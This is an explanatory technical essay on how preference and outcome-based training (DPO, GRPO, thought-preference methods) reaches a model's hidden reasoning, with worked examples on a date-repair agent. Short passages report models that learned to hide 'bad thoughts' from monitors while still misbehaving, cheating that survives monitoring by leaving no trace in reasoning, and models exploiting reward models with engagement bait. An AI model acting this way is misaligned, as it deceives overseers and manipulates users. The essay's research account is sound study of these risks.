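# How preferences over outcomes shape a model's intermediate computation

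## What is being trained, and what does the judge see?

Training on outcomes improves an AI system by judging what it produces, without showing it how to get there. A person or a program judges the result of each attempt, and a learning algorithm then adjusts the system to make better results more likely. Developers use this method to train chatbots, robots, and language models that write out long reasoning before they answer. All of these systems compute something on the way to the result. Usually the same adjustable numbers, the model's weights, produce both the intermediate computation and the result, so changing the weights to improve the results tends to change the computation too, even if nobody ever looked at it.

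### An agent with a program to repair

Suppose a company has a small function that miscounts the days between two dates whenever a 29 February lies in between. The company gives the function to an agent, a language model that can use tools as well as write text. In attempt A, the agent reads the code and writes a few lines of reasoning, guessing that time zones are to blame. It runs a test, which fails for two dates in early 2024. It then writes more reasoning, concluding that time zones are not the cause and that the code assumes every year has 365 days. Finally, it adds the correct leap-year rule and submits the repair.

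In attempt B, the same agent starts from the same code, but this time it mentions leap years at the start of its reasoning. It runs the same test, gets the same failure, and submits a shortcut that adds one day to any interval containing 29 February 2024. The test now passes, but the code still miscalculates any interval containing 29 February 2020. A judge who tries both repairs on a wider set of dates prefers A.

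That judgement is a *trajectory preference*, which ranks one whole attempt, or its result, above another. A *trajectory* is the full record of an attempt, including the agent's observations, reasoning and actions. Running the test and submitting the repair are *environment actions*, outputs that affect the world or that the judge evaluates. The lines of reasoning are *internal steps*, which affect what the agent does next but do not themselves change the world or the judged output. They are still internal if a judge reads them, because the company receives the repair, not the reasoning.

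The *policy* is the model seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible next step. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) sets this out for language-model agents. Given a goal $g$ and an observation $o_1$, the policy samples a reasoning trace $y_1$ and then an action $a_1$ that depends on the reasoning, and the environment answers the action with the next observation. A reward comes only at the end, for success. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, gives the probability of a trajectory as a product of the starting state, every choice by the policy and every response of the environment. With the reasoning as a factor of its own, the product for the repair agent becomes

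$$p(\tau) = p(g, o_1)\prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)\;\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t, y_t)\;p(o_{t+1} \mid o_{\le t}, a_{\le t}),$$

where $h_t$ stands for the goal and the whole record up to observation $o_t$, and $\theta$ for the weights. The reasoning $y_t$ does not occur in the environment's factor, since the computer runs the test in the same way whatever the agent wrote beforehand. So the reasoning can affect the repair only by changing which actions follow. The weights $\theta$, on the other hand, sit in both of the policy's factors. Training can get more good repairs by changing how the agent reasons or by changing how it acts on a given piece of reasoning, and a verdict on the repair does not settle which.

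The split between reasoning and acting is fairly standard. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent's outputs into text, which doesn't change the outside world, and actions, which query a tool or change the environment. One policy produces both. This division differs slightly from the one above, because it would count a written answer to a user as text. For training, that answer belongs with the actions, because the judge reads it.

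Real attempts are much longer than A and B. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites one set-up on SWE-bench, a benchmark of bugs from real software projects, in which agents took about 64 turns and used about 131,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. Training then has to rely on one verdict at the end for the whole attempt. Working out which steps helped or hurt the result is the problem of *credit assignment*.

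### Steps that a judge can read and steps that it cannot

Besides written reasoning, a model's internal steps can include computations that produce no text. Many robots use a diffusion model, which starts with random numbers and refines them over several passes, called *denoising steps*, until they form a movement. Only the final version reaches the motors. Some language models have *recurrent depth*, meaning they send their hidden state (the long list of numbers that carries the computation) through the same layers several times before writing a token.

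A judge can therefore read only the reasoning trace in any ordinary sense, so with written reasoning the developer can choose to judge either the steps or the result. An engineer can print out a half-denoised movement, but it is a jittery list of joint positions, and it is hard to say what would make one such list better than another. A hidden state is even harder to judge because its numbers have no agreed meaning. For these two kinds, judging the result is close to the default, and anyone who wants to supervise the steps must first find some substitute for reading them.

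### From a preference to a changed model

The modern form of the method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games and asked which clip was better. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole trajectories. Short clips let the team gather about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. People compared records of observations and actions that contained no written reasoning, so the question of how to treat reasoning did not arise.

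Using human judgement directly would have taken too much of people's time, because reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward) needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the *reward model*, to give scores that agree with people's comparisons. Its training uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one item to the other. The policy then makes new attempts, the reward model scores them, and the learning algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. People had to give feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did.

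Lambert notes that developers usually treat a language model's whole response as one action with one score. When a program can check the result, they mostly don't use a reward model. This is the case for the repair agent, where a program can run the function on a set of dates and give 1 if every count is right and 0 if any is wrong. If one attempt passes and another fails, their scores still amount to a preference for the one that passes.

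Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reinforcement learning. It trains the policy directly on a fixed collection of pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response and lowering that of the other, relative to a frozen earlier copy of the model. The policy's own probabilities replace the separate reward model. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), DPO needs two models in memory, while the classic pipeline needs four. But DPO compares whole responses, so a single mistake in a long chain of reasoning counts against everything around it. Applied to the repair agent, DPO would make B's correct diagnosis less likely along with B's bad shortcut.

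Xiao and colleagues think the classic pipeline does better on this score, because it usually includes a value model, a network that estimates at each token how well things are likely to go from there. Zhang is less sure and notes that the quality of those estimates is still in dispute. In any case, many developers of reasoning models have dropped the value model. They use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has the policy attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt with the rest of the group. If attempt $i$ gets reward $r_i$, its *advantage*, meaning how much better it turned out than expected, is

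$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose the agent tries the repair 16 times and 4 repairs pass. The mean reward is 0.25, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. If attempt A passed, the guess about time zones gets the same 1.7 as the leap-year rule. If all 16 attempts pass, or all fail, there is no difference in reward to learn from. Lambert reports that many teams therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

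One more force acts on the policy. Reward models are imperfect, and a policy that chases their scores for long enough tends to find responses that score well and are no good. The usual brake is a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a *reference model*, typically the model as it was before this stage of training:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

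A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model. The penalty normally covers the whole generated text, whatever the judge reads, so it keeps even unread reasoning near the reference model's wording. But the penalty has been getting weaker. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) set $\beta$ to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 training steps, which limits how fast the policy drifts more than how far. Several later projects, including Magistral and Skywork OR-1, removed the penalty altogether. Lambert attributes this to longer training runs and to rewards that are harder to exploit.

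### What the judge looks at, and how many verdicts it gives

Two terms cover most of the literature. *Outcome supervision* is training on a judgement of the end result only, and *process supervision* is training on judgements of the individual steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two on a natural-language task. It used "process-based" slightly more broadly, to include imitation of solutions written by people.

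The pair of terms hides a third possibility, because what a judge reads and how many verdicts it gives are separate matters.

| What the judge reads | What it returns | On the two repairs |
|---|---|---|
| The result only | One verdict per attempt | A wins, since its function is right for every year |
| The whole trajectory | One verdict per attempt | A probably wins, but its detour through time zones may cost it something |
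| The whole trajectory | One verdict per step | Time-zone guess bad, leap-year diagnosis good in both attempts, B's shortcut bad |

The middle row rewards different behavior from outcome supervision, though people often group them because both yield a single number at the end. When the judge reads only the function, reasoning can earn reward only by leading to a better function. If the judge reads everything, the reasoning can also earn reward by how it looks, so an agent that learns to leave out its wrong guesses would score better without making better repairs. Verdicts on single steps also show where a mistake is. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) explains this for labels that stop at the first error. An overall verdict and a set of step labels carry the same information if the solution is correct. If it is wrong, the overall verdict shows only that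 there is a mistake somewhere, while the step labels locate the first one.

Lightman and colleagues also compared the three cases on competition mathematics. They labelled one set of solutions in three ways: by checking the final answer, by taking one verdict per solution from a large reward model that had read the steps, and by taking that model's verdict on every step. They trained small reward models on each kind of label and used them to pick the best of up to 500 solutions to new problems. The models trained on step labels picked best. Those trained on single verdicts came second, clearly ahead of those trained on the final-answer check, because a judge that reads the steps can mark down a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. The middle row is therefore a distinct case in practice too. However, they used the labels only to train reward models, not the model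 that wrote the solutions, so the experiment leaves open how each judge would affect a policy's reasoning.

One model can have several judges of different kinds. *DeepSeek-R1* describes rewards in mathematics and code for a correct result and for putting the reasoning inside the right tags. For general requests, a helpfulness judge read only the final summary, a restriction the developers chose to minimize interference with the reasoning. A safety judge read the entire response, including the reasoning, and gave one verdict. Another reward measured the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. Whether DeepSeek-R1 "had outcome supervision" therefore depends on the kind of request and on which property of the reasoning one has in mind.

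Other developers deliberately keep their judges away from the reasoning. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company decided not to directly optimise the reasoning traces of these two models, whose weights are downloadable. OpenAI had earlier found that models punished for "bad thoughts" could learn to hide them and misbehave anyway. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes avoiding direct optimisation of reasoning, in both style and content, as the norm in frontier training.

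### What is pushed, what is left free, and what moves by accident?

Training affects a model's reasoning even when the judge doesn't see it. For any such system, the question is which features of the internal steps training pushes in a definite direction, which it leaves free, and which it changes without anyone intending it.

When a judge scores results, training reinforces whatever reasoning helps to get better results. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, was rewarded only for correct results and for format. During training, its accuracy on a set of problems from the AIME, a hard mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew steadily longer, with more checking and more revisiting of earlier steps, although neither reward depended on length or checking. Longer reasoning presumably helped the model get more answers right, but the fact that length and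 accuracy rose together does not prove it.

When the judge sees only results, any feature of the reasoning that doesn't affect the result is free to vary. If the repair agent fixes the function equally well after tidy prose, rough notes or a mixture of two languages, the judge gives all three the same score. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single trace, and its reasoning was hard to read. DeepSeek responded by adding a reward for keeping to one language. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this reward slightly lowered performance, which suggests either that the language of the reasoning had some effect on the results or that any added objective slightly reduces performance on the main one.

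Training can shape the reasoning by accident in several ways. The time-zone guess in attempt A becomes more likely only because it appeared in an attempt that was rewarded. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper on whether people can go on learning about a model by reading its reasoning, describes three less obvious ways this could happen but doesn't measure them. The first is *feedback spillover*. Because the same weights partly produce the reasoning and the answer, training the answers to please a judge may also make the reasoning more pleasing, even if the judge never reads it. Second, raters who see the reasoning while they score the answers may let it influence their scores, and a reward model fitted to those scores carries the influence into later training, even if that reward model reads only answers. The third is the slowest. If developers read the traces to catch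 agents cheating on a task, fix the task and train again, then over many rounds the cheating that survives is the kind that leaves no sign in the reasoning.

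## What does a preference between two whole trajectories say about the steps inside them?

The judge of the two date repairs returned one verdict, that attempt A was better than attempt B. To learn from it, an algorithm needs numbers. The usual approach assumes that every step carries some reward, that the judge responds to the sum of the rewards, and that the judge errs more often when the two sums are close. The sum over a whole attempt is its *return*, $R(\tau)$. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the probability that the judge prefers attempt 1:

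$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{R(\tau_1)}}{e^{R(\tau_1)}+e^{R(\tau_2)}} = \sigma\big(R(\tau_1)-R(\tau_2)\big), \qquad R(\tau)=\sum_t r(s_t,a_t).$$

Here $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking step $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

Christiano and colleagues compare this formula to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The formula does not depend on timing, so a good step counts the same wherever it comes. They also allow for a 10% chance that a person answers at random, since people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

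### One total, many divisions

If two three-step attempts have returns of 3 and 1, the model predicts that the judge prefers the better one with probability $\sigma(2)$, or about 0.88. The return of 3 could come from step rewards of (0, 0, 3), where only the last step matters, (1, 1, 1), where all three steps help equally, or (5, −4, 2), where the middle step was a bad mistake. The prediction is 0.88 in each case, so the comparison constrains the difference between the returns but not how each return is divided among the steps. It doesn't determine the returns themselves either, because returns of 103 and 101 would also give 0.88.

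More comparisons can help if the same step, taken in the same situation, appears in many attempts alongside different steps. The totals then form a system of equations, which may determine some of the step rewards. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out how far this can go with unlimited data and a judge whose errors follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The data determine the reward of every possible step if the judge compares fragments of every length, down to single steps. If the judge compares only whole attempts from the start, one large family of changes to the step rewards can't be detected from the data.

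That family is *potential-based reward shaping*. Attach any number $\Phi(s)$, a "potential", to each situation, with zero for situations in which the attempt is over. Then change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

(With discounting, a factor $\gamma$ multiplies $\Phi(s')$.) When we add up the rewards, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. Only the potential of the starting situation remains, and it is the same for both attempts. In the example, potentials of 0, 1, 2 and 0 along the better attempt change its rewards from (0, 0, 3) to (1, 1, 1).

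For a language model, this freedom is as large as possible. The model's state is the entire text so far, and two different beginnings never lead to the same text. A potential can therefore take a separate value after every beginning, which is enough to turn any division of the total reward among the steps into any other. In practice, a reward model narrows the choice because a neural network tends to give similar steps similar rewards. This narrowing comes partly from how the network generalises and partly from the judge.

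How the reward is divided among the steps doesn't change which policies are optimal, as Ng and colleagues proved for shaping in 1999. But real training stops well short of the optimum, and a reward is much easier to learn from when it arrives near the step responsible for it. Christiano and colleagues found that on some tasks their agents did better with human comparisons than with the task's true reward, and suggested that people's judgements had produced a better-shaped reward. The division also matters to anyone who wants to read the learned step rewards as an assessment of the steps.

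Comparisons also can't determine the reward of steps that no attempt can reach, which becomes a problem if developers later use the reward somewhere those steps are possible. A judge who sometimes errs can reveal more about the reward than one who never does, if errors are more common when the two attempts are closer in reward. A perfect judge reveals only the order of the attempts, but if a judge picks the better attempt 88% of the time for one pair and 60% for another, we also learn that the first pair has the larger gap in reward. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the errors.

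Short clips have their own weakness, which Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) encountered in their experiments for *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. If all clips are the same length, adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change any comparison, but it can reverse the task. An agent that loses a point per step hurries to its goal, while one that gains a point per step avoids the goal for as long as it can. Comparing whole attempts of different lengths removes this ambiguity because the constant then changes the difference between their totals.

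### Do people add up rewards or look for mistakes?

All this assumes that judges respond to summed reward, which Knox and colleagues doubt, at least for short clips. For example, in a game where the player loses one point per move, one clip might show the player taking two steps towards the goal and another might show two steps away from it. Both clips add up to −2, so someone judging by summed reward would be indifferent, but most people would prefer the first.

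Their alternative is that people judge *regret*, meaning how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. Let $V^*(s)$ be the return that a perfect player could still collect from situation $s$. If actions have predictable effects, the regret of a clip $c$ that runs from $s_0$ to $s_T$ is

$$\text{regret}(c) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_T)\Big).$$

Regret is also the sum of the shortfalls of the individual steps. A step's shortfall is its *optimal advantage* with the sign reversed, where the advantage is zero if the step was as good as any available and negative otherwise.

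To test the two views, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game on a grid, with its rewards explained in dollars, and then asked them to compare short clips. They kept 1,812 comparisons from 50 people after excluding those who had misunderstood the game. Regret predicted the choices better, with an average error (cross-entropy, where lower is better) of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for a coin toss. Reward functions fitted with the regret model also led to good policies more often when data were scarce. The study used only one small game, and its players were carefully instructed. The regret view also requires judges who can recognise good play, and someone who can't program may not know which steps of a code repair were mistakes.

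The two models predict the same preferences between whole attempts if both attempts start in the same situation and run to the end, and actions have predictable effects, because $V^*(s_T)$ is then zero and $V^*(s_0)$ cancels. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses simulated judges who compare whole trajectories by summed reward. It presents this as the more principled choice, although it makes credit assignment harder than comparing clips.

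The two views differ in how they score the steps. Suppose a correct date repair earns 1 and everything else earns 0. On the summed-reward view, attempt A's guess, test, diagnosis and repair have rewards of (0, 0, 0, 1), while B's diagnosis, test and shortcut have (0, 0, 0). On the regret view, A has (0, 0, 0, 0) and B has (0, 0, −1). A leads by 1 either way, but the lead comes from credit for A's final repair under summed reward and from a penalty on B's shortcut under regret. A's time-zone guess scores 0 on both views, because it did nothing by itself and a perfect agent could still recover from it without losing any reward.

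Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, asked what happens if people judge trajectories by regret while the algorithm assumes they judge by summed reward. The algorithm then learns the optimal advantage and treats it as a reward. In principle this is harmless and even helpful, because the optimal advantage is the true reward shaped with $V^*$ as the potential. In simulations, agents learned faster from it than from the true reward. But errors in the learned advantages can do damage. If the advantages around a loop sum to more than zero, an agent that plans ahead can increase its total reward by repeating the loop forever.

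The same paper applies the idea to chatbots, which developers commonly train to give the highest-scoring reply without considering later turns of the conversation. Ignoring later turns is hard to justify if the score is a reward, but makes sense if it is an optimal advantage, which already takes the future into account. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) points out that the standard method for language models follows from either view, so the method's success is no evidence about which view is true of people.

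### The division that DPO produces

Whatever the data leave open, a trained model ends up with some definite probability for every step. DPO makes the resulting division easy to write down. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum. The quantity that DPO compares between two responses therefore splits up as

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)},$$

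where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, and $s_t$ the prompt plus all tokens before $y_t$. Each term on the right acts as an *implicit reward* for one token. With $\beta = 0.1$, a token that has become twice as likely as under the reference model gets about 0.07, and one that has become half as likely gets −0.07. DPO is then the Bradley–Terry model with these terms as the step rewards.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, showed what the terms mean when training has fully succeeded. Let $V(s)$ be the value of a situation and $Q(s,a)$ the value of taking step $a$ there, both with the KL penalty counted in. Two standard equations hold for the best policy $\pi^*$:

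$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}, \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s) + V(s').$$

Taking the logarithm of the first and substituting the second gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s).$$

This is reward shaping again, with $V$ as the potential. Several ways of dividing reward among tokens can fit the same preferences, and DPO arrives at the one in which each token's implicit reward includes the change in $V$ that the token causes. When the judge gives a reward only at the end, the implicit reward of every earlier token is exactly $V(s')-V(s)$.

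The judge is not the only source of those prospects. For a reward $R$ at the end, the two equations also give

$$V(s) = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{R/\beta}\mid s\big],$$

an average over the ways in which the *reference model* would finish from $s$. Suppose a correct repair earns 1, $\beta$ is 1, and the reference model repairs the function correctly 20% of the time from the start. If it succeeds 80% of the time once it has written down the leap-year diagnosis, the diagnosis gets an implicit reward of about 0.57 and the rest of a correct attempt gets 0.14. Now swap in a reference model that is good at diagnosis but clumsy with code, and succeeds only 30% of the time after the diagnosis. The diagnosis gets 0.12 and the rest gets 0.58. The judge, the verdicts and the total of about 0.7 are the same in both cases. A large implicit reward on a piece of reasoning thus depends partly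 on how much the reference model needed that reasoning.

The reference model also affects the sign of each token's implicit reward. Averaged over the tokens that the reference model would choose, the implicit reward is $-\beta$ times a KL divergence, so it falls below zero as soon as the policy moves away from the reference model. Developers often train the reference model to imitate the preferred responses. In that case, as Rafailov and colleagues explain, DPO should make even the preferred responses less likely, and the rejected ones even less likely, so a negative reward on a token in a preferred response doesn't mean that the token was a mistake.

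Rafailov and colleagues tested whether these implicit rewards can find a mistake. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, then took a correct summary about a job offer and planted two errors, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level post to a management one. The implicit rewards identified the wrong words and stayed about the same elsewhere, although the training data contained only judgments of whole summaries. This is encouraging, but it rests on a few examples that the researchers inspected by eye, and each error could be recognized where it occurred. It is harder to locate a reasoning error whose effects appear twenty steps later.

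Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, describe DPO as lacking this ability. They apply the same loss to agents that use tools over many turns, and object that every action in an attempt receives the same supervision, whatever it contributed. The two accounts are compatible, because Truong and colleagues are describing a single update and Rafailov and colleagues a finished model. In one update, DPO pushes up the log-probability of every token in the preferred attempt with the same weight, $\beta(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model currently gives to the judge's choice, and pushes down every token in the rejected attempt equally hard. Differences between steps appear only over many pairs, as steps common to preferred and rejected attempts receive opposing pushes and steps found mostly in preferred attempts gain. With few pairs and long attempts,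 those differences may never emerge. Truong and colleagues respond by adding comparisons between matched steps.

A different loss divides the same trajectory preferences into different step rewards. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a trajectory-level loss that omits the reference model and compares the policy's own probabilities, raised to a power $\alpha$. Each step's implicit reward is then $\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$, which is never above zero and is lowest for the steps that are least likely under the policy, even if they are just as unlikely under the reference model.

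### When the judge never sees the thoughts

A clean way to test how judging only the result affects the steps is to hide the steps from the judge but still train on them. Wu and colleagues did this in *Thinking LLMs* (2024) with a method called Thought Preference Optimization (TPO). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that Meta had trained to answer directly, and prompted it to write down its thoughts before each response. The model produced eight outputs for each instruction, and a judge model scored only the responses. The researchers then used the outputs with the best and worst responses, including the thoughts, as the preferred and rejected examples for DPO. They repeated this for up to four rounds, with 5,000 new instructions each time.

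They had two reasons for hiding the thoughts. First, no available judge could assess thoughts, and collecting human thoughts to train one would be hard. Second, users want a good response, and scoring the thoughts separately might steer training away from that.

For comparison, they trained the same chatbot in the same way without thoughts. They also tried two prompts, a generic one that left the form of the thoughts open and a specific one that asked for a draft and an evaluation of it. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and the average length of the thoughts on separate validation prompts. In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 compares a model's responses with those of a fixed reference model.

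| Round | Direct answers, win rate | Generic thoughts, win rate | Generic thoughts, characters | Draft-and-evaluate thoughts, win rate | Draft-and-evaluate thoughts, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.9% | 17.3% | 815 | 16.4% | 2,125 |
| 1 | 37.6% | 32.8% | 605 | 31.0% | 1,560 |
| 2 | 41.1% | 43.0% | 467 | 44.9% | 1,430 |
| 3 | 45.2% | 47.0% | 346 | 52.5% | 1,320 |
| 4 | 48.4% | 50.2% | 314 | 50.8% | 1,494 |

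Before training, thinking made the responses worse, but after two rounds of training the thinking models had overtaken the direct one. The paper's headline gain of 4.1 points compares each kind of model's best round, and after four rounds the lead was about 2 points. On Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark with harder prompts, the draft-and-evaluate model reached 37.3%, against 33.0% for the best comparable direct model. But with another judge and synthetic instructions, thinking ended nearly 9 points behind. Judging only the responses can evidently train a model to use its thoughts, though not in every set-up. The comparison also doesn't show whether training improved the thoughts themselves or the model's ability to respond after whatever thoughts it produced.

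Wu and colleagues didn't reward short thoughts, but generic thoughts shrank by 61% and draft-and-evaluate thoughts by 30%. They did penalise long responses, to keep the judge's bias toward length from inflating them. That penalty may also have shortened the thoughts through feedback spillover, but the experiment doesn't test this.

The thoughts also worked better for some tasks than others. Only 2.2% of the training instructions were about mathematics. On school-level word problems, with instructions to give only the number as the response, the untrained model with thoughts got 57.2% right. After four rounds of training with generic thoughts and the instructions used for the table, it got 10.2%, but it still got 78.5% when it could show its working in the response. So the model seems to have kept doing the calculation in the response instead of moving it into the thoughts. The draft-and-evaluate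 model sometimes went through several unrequested rounds of drafting and lost track of the problem before reaching an answer.

Researchers soon applied the idea to models that act as judges, whose verdicts a program can check. *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes EvalPlanner, which keeps thoughts that lead to the correct verdict, trains a model to imitate them, and runs two rounds of DPO. *Think-J* (2025) also trains a judge's thinking based on whether its verdicts are correct, using only 9,832 examples. By contrast, *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) introduces a reward model that scores the reasoning trace and ignores the response.

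The closest successor for general chat is reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT), from Bhaskar, Ye and Chen's *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025). A reward model again scores only the response. Most of their models first learned a thinking format from about 6,000 examples written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then trained on 7,500 real user requests. They compared each thinking model with one trained the same way without thoughts. Their best model, based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged 44.0 on three chat benchmarks, against 35.8 for its non-thinking counterpart. Across all their benchmarks, which included creative writing and general knowledge, thinking usually added 1.5 to 4 points. In one comparison, RLMT beat TPO by an average of 19 points.

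Reinforcement learning changed the style of the model's thoughts in ways nobody had specified. Before it, the model tended to plan the sections of a response in order. Afterwards, it more often listed the constraints first, grouped related ideas, and went back to revise earlier parts of the plan. To exploit the reward model, models without thoughts relied on surface features such as bullet lists, while thinking models used subtler tricks such as bait to keep the user engaged.

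In the RLMT run for which Bhaskar and colleagues plot length, the thoughts grew longer during training, whereas under TPO they grew shorter. The judge saw no thoughts in either method, so hiding them does not by itself determine whether they get longer or shorter. The difference could come from the starting models, the learning algorithms, the data, or the treatment of response length, which TPO held steady and RLMT allowed to grow.

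## How does a signal given at the end reach a single internal step?

In RLMT, the reward model's input never included the thoughts, yet training changed how the models planned their responses. The score affected the thoughts through the *policy gradient*, the rule behind most reinforcement learning for language models.

### One multiplier for thinking and acting

The aim of training is a high average reward, $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$, over the attempts that the policy makes. To raise it, the algorithm needs the gradient $\nabla_\theta J$, the direction in which a small change to the weights increases the average fastest. The average is a sum over all possible attempts, each counted with its probability $p(\tau)$, and the weights affect only those probabilities. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$, the gradient of the sum is again an average, which the algorithm can estimate from a sample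 of attempts:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta p(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(\tau)\big].$$

For the repair agent, $p(\tau)$ was a product of factors for the reasoning $y_t$, the actions $a_t$ and the environment's responses. Its logarithm is a sum. The environment's terms don't contain $\theta$, so they drop out:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid h_t)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t,y_t)\big)\Big].$$

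Each term in the sum is the direction that makes one step more likely, and the same number $R(\tau)$ multiplies every term. The formula treats thinking and acting steps alike, whether or not the judge could see them. The sum has no term for the output of the test that the agent ran, because the computer produced that text. In practice, developers mask such text out of the update, as *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) describes for agents.

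GRPO adds little to this formula beyond subtracting the group's mean reward. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) give the derivation in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* and prove that GRPO's equal advantage for every token follows from having a reward only at the end and no discounting. If rewards are 0 or 1, the update is proportional to the average direction of the passing attempts minus that of the failing ones. Researchers have proposed many ways to divide credit more finely, but *SAEPO* (November 2026) still described a single advantage for all tokens as typical.

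### Baselines, critics and noise

Subtracting the mean is an example of a *baseline*, a number taken off the reward before it multiplies the steps. If an agent usually passes, a pass contains little news, and the baseline shrinks the push accordingly. It also does no harm to the average. The probabilities of all possible next steps add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so for any baseline $b(s)$ that doesn't depend on the step chosen,

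$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,b(s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

(The group mean includes the attempt's own reward, which shrinks the expected gradient by a constant factor but doesn't turn it.)

GRPO's baseline estimates the chance of success at the start of the task. The value model of the classic pipeline, also called a *critic*, instead estimates the chance of success $V(s_t)$ at every point in the task. The step at time $t$ gets credit for how much it changes this estimate, $\delta_t = V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$. At the last step, the actual reward replaces $V(s_{t+1})$. If the leap-year diagnosis raises the chance of a correct repair from 0.3 to 0.8, it gets a credit of 0.5, while a polite opening that leaves the chance unchanged gets 0.

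That works only as well as the critic does. The usual compromise, generalised advantage estimation, adds up the later changes with shrinking weights:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

With $\lambda=0$, the credit depends entirely on the critic's next estimate. With $\lambda=1$, the sum reduces to $R-V(s_t)$, which relies less on the critic but includes the randomness of everything that happens afterwards. At $\lambda=0.95$, the actual reward reaches a token 100 places before the end with a weight of only 0.6%, so nearly all of that token's credit comes from the critic. Discounting, which multiplies a reward by a factor $\gamma<1$ for every step of delay, also cuts noise from distant events, but at $\gamma=0.99$ a token 1,000 places before the end gets about 0.004% of the reward. Training on reasoning traces therefore normally sets $\gamma$ to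 1 (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026, *RREDCoT*).

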